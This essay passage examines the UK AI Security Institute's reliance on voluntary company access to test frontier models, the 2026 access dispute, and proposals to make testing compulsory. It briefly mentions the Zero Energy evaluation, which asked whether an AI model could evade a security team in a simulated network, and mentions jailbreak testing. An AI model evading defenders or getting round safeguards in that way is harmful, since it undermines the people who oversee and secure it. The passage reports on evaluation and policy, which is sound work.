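In the National Cyber Security Centre's response to the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh cautioned that the test didn't show a model could evade a capable security team. Limiting what people should conclude from the result was as real a use of the evidence as raising the alarm. But the centre had helped to review the simulated network, so it wasn't an entirely independent judge.

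Other government work has drawn less on these papers. When the Government Office for Science revised its scenarios in June 2026, it cited METR on the pace of progress and Epoch on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI had published on both subjects, but its estimates covered narrower skills or relied on other organisations' scores, so officials who want one figure for AI as a whole still have reason to look outside the government.

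Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, reportedly lobbied the White House in the autumn of 2026 to restore AISI's access to American models. This shows that the government valued AISI's testing enough to spend diplomatic effort on it, but not that any particular result had changed a policy.

### Testing by invitation

The dispute over access exposed a weakness that experts had noticed on the day Sunak announced the institute. AISI can test unreleased models only if companies agree, and it can't make them delay a release. In his speech, Sunak presented this as an advantage, saying that companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". He had also said that the public should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", but under a voluntary system companies still decide whether anyone else tests their models.

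The Bletchley agreement was never very firm. According to the chair's summary, companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models. The UK government didn't define "appropriate" in the summary, and read strictly, the promise covered only one generation of models. A week later, ministers described it to Parliament more broadly, as a joint agreement to test frontier models before and after release.

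Several participants at the summit suggested that governments would eventually have to turn voluntary commitments into law, and others suggested that companies should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. Another proposal was to test models early in training, which would cover models that companies use internally before release.

In 2023, Rogoyski proposed judging the new institute by whether it would get access to models from the United States, China and elsewhere, could test them quickly, and could influence how companies released them around the world.

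AISI had good access to models for two years, then had difficulty getting access to Mythos 5.1. It can download and test open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro without permission, but only after their release. It had results for GPT-5.5 within weeks of those for Claude Mythos Preview, but building a hard new test, such as Zero Energy, takes months.

AISI's influence on model releases is harder to judge, because a company may not announce that it has fixed a weakness AISI found. AISI's experts look for jailbreaks, and developers can use the results to repair their safeguards, but a company that disagreed with AISI could still release its model.

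Wheeler proposed making external testing part of an approval process for new models. Zucker was similarly concerned that the government's plans would identify problems without providing any way to limit the harm. A legal requirement would give AISI's findings consequences and stop a company from withdrawing from testing whenever it expected a bad result. AISI might also feel freer to name the models on its charts, since it would no longer depend on the companies' goodwill.

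A British law would not have solved everything that went wrong in 2026. Some of the restrictions on access reportedly came from the American government, and an American company can't easily obey two governments that give it opposite instructions. If Britain banned the sale of untested models, the company might give up its British customers, and the model would still exist. In 2023 Matthias Holweg, a professor at Oxford's business school, expected American lawmakers, the EU and the largest companies to decide how AI was regulated, and called Britain's choices "quite frankly irrelevant to most AI operators".

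That was too pessimistic about testing, since companies gave AISI access for years without any law requiring it. It may have been right about compulsion. Voluntary access also let AISI begin testing within months in 2023, instead of waiting for Parliament to legislate.

Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh had predicted that the institute would concentrate "quite narrowly" on national security threats, probably in close collaboration with the dominant companies. Sunak had promised that it would examine everything "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the institute changed its name and emphasised risks with security implications, which moved it closer to Rovatsos's prediction. He was not entirely right, because the institute also studies political persuasion and emotional dependence. But for persuasion research it can recruit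 its own participants and use models already on sale, so it needs much less help from the companies than it does to test a dangerous model before release.
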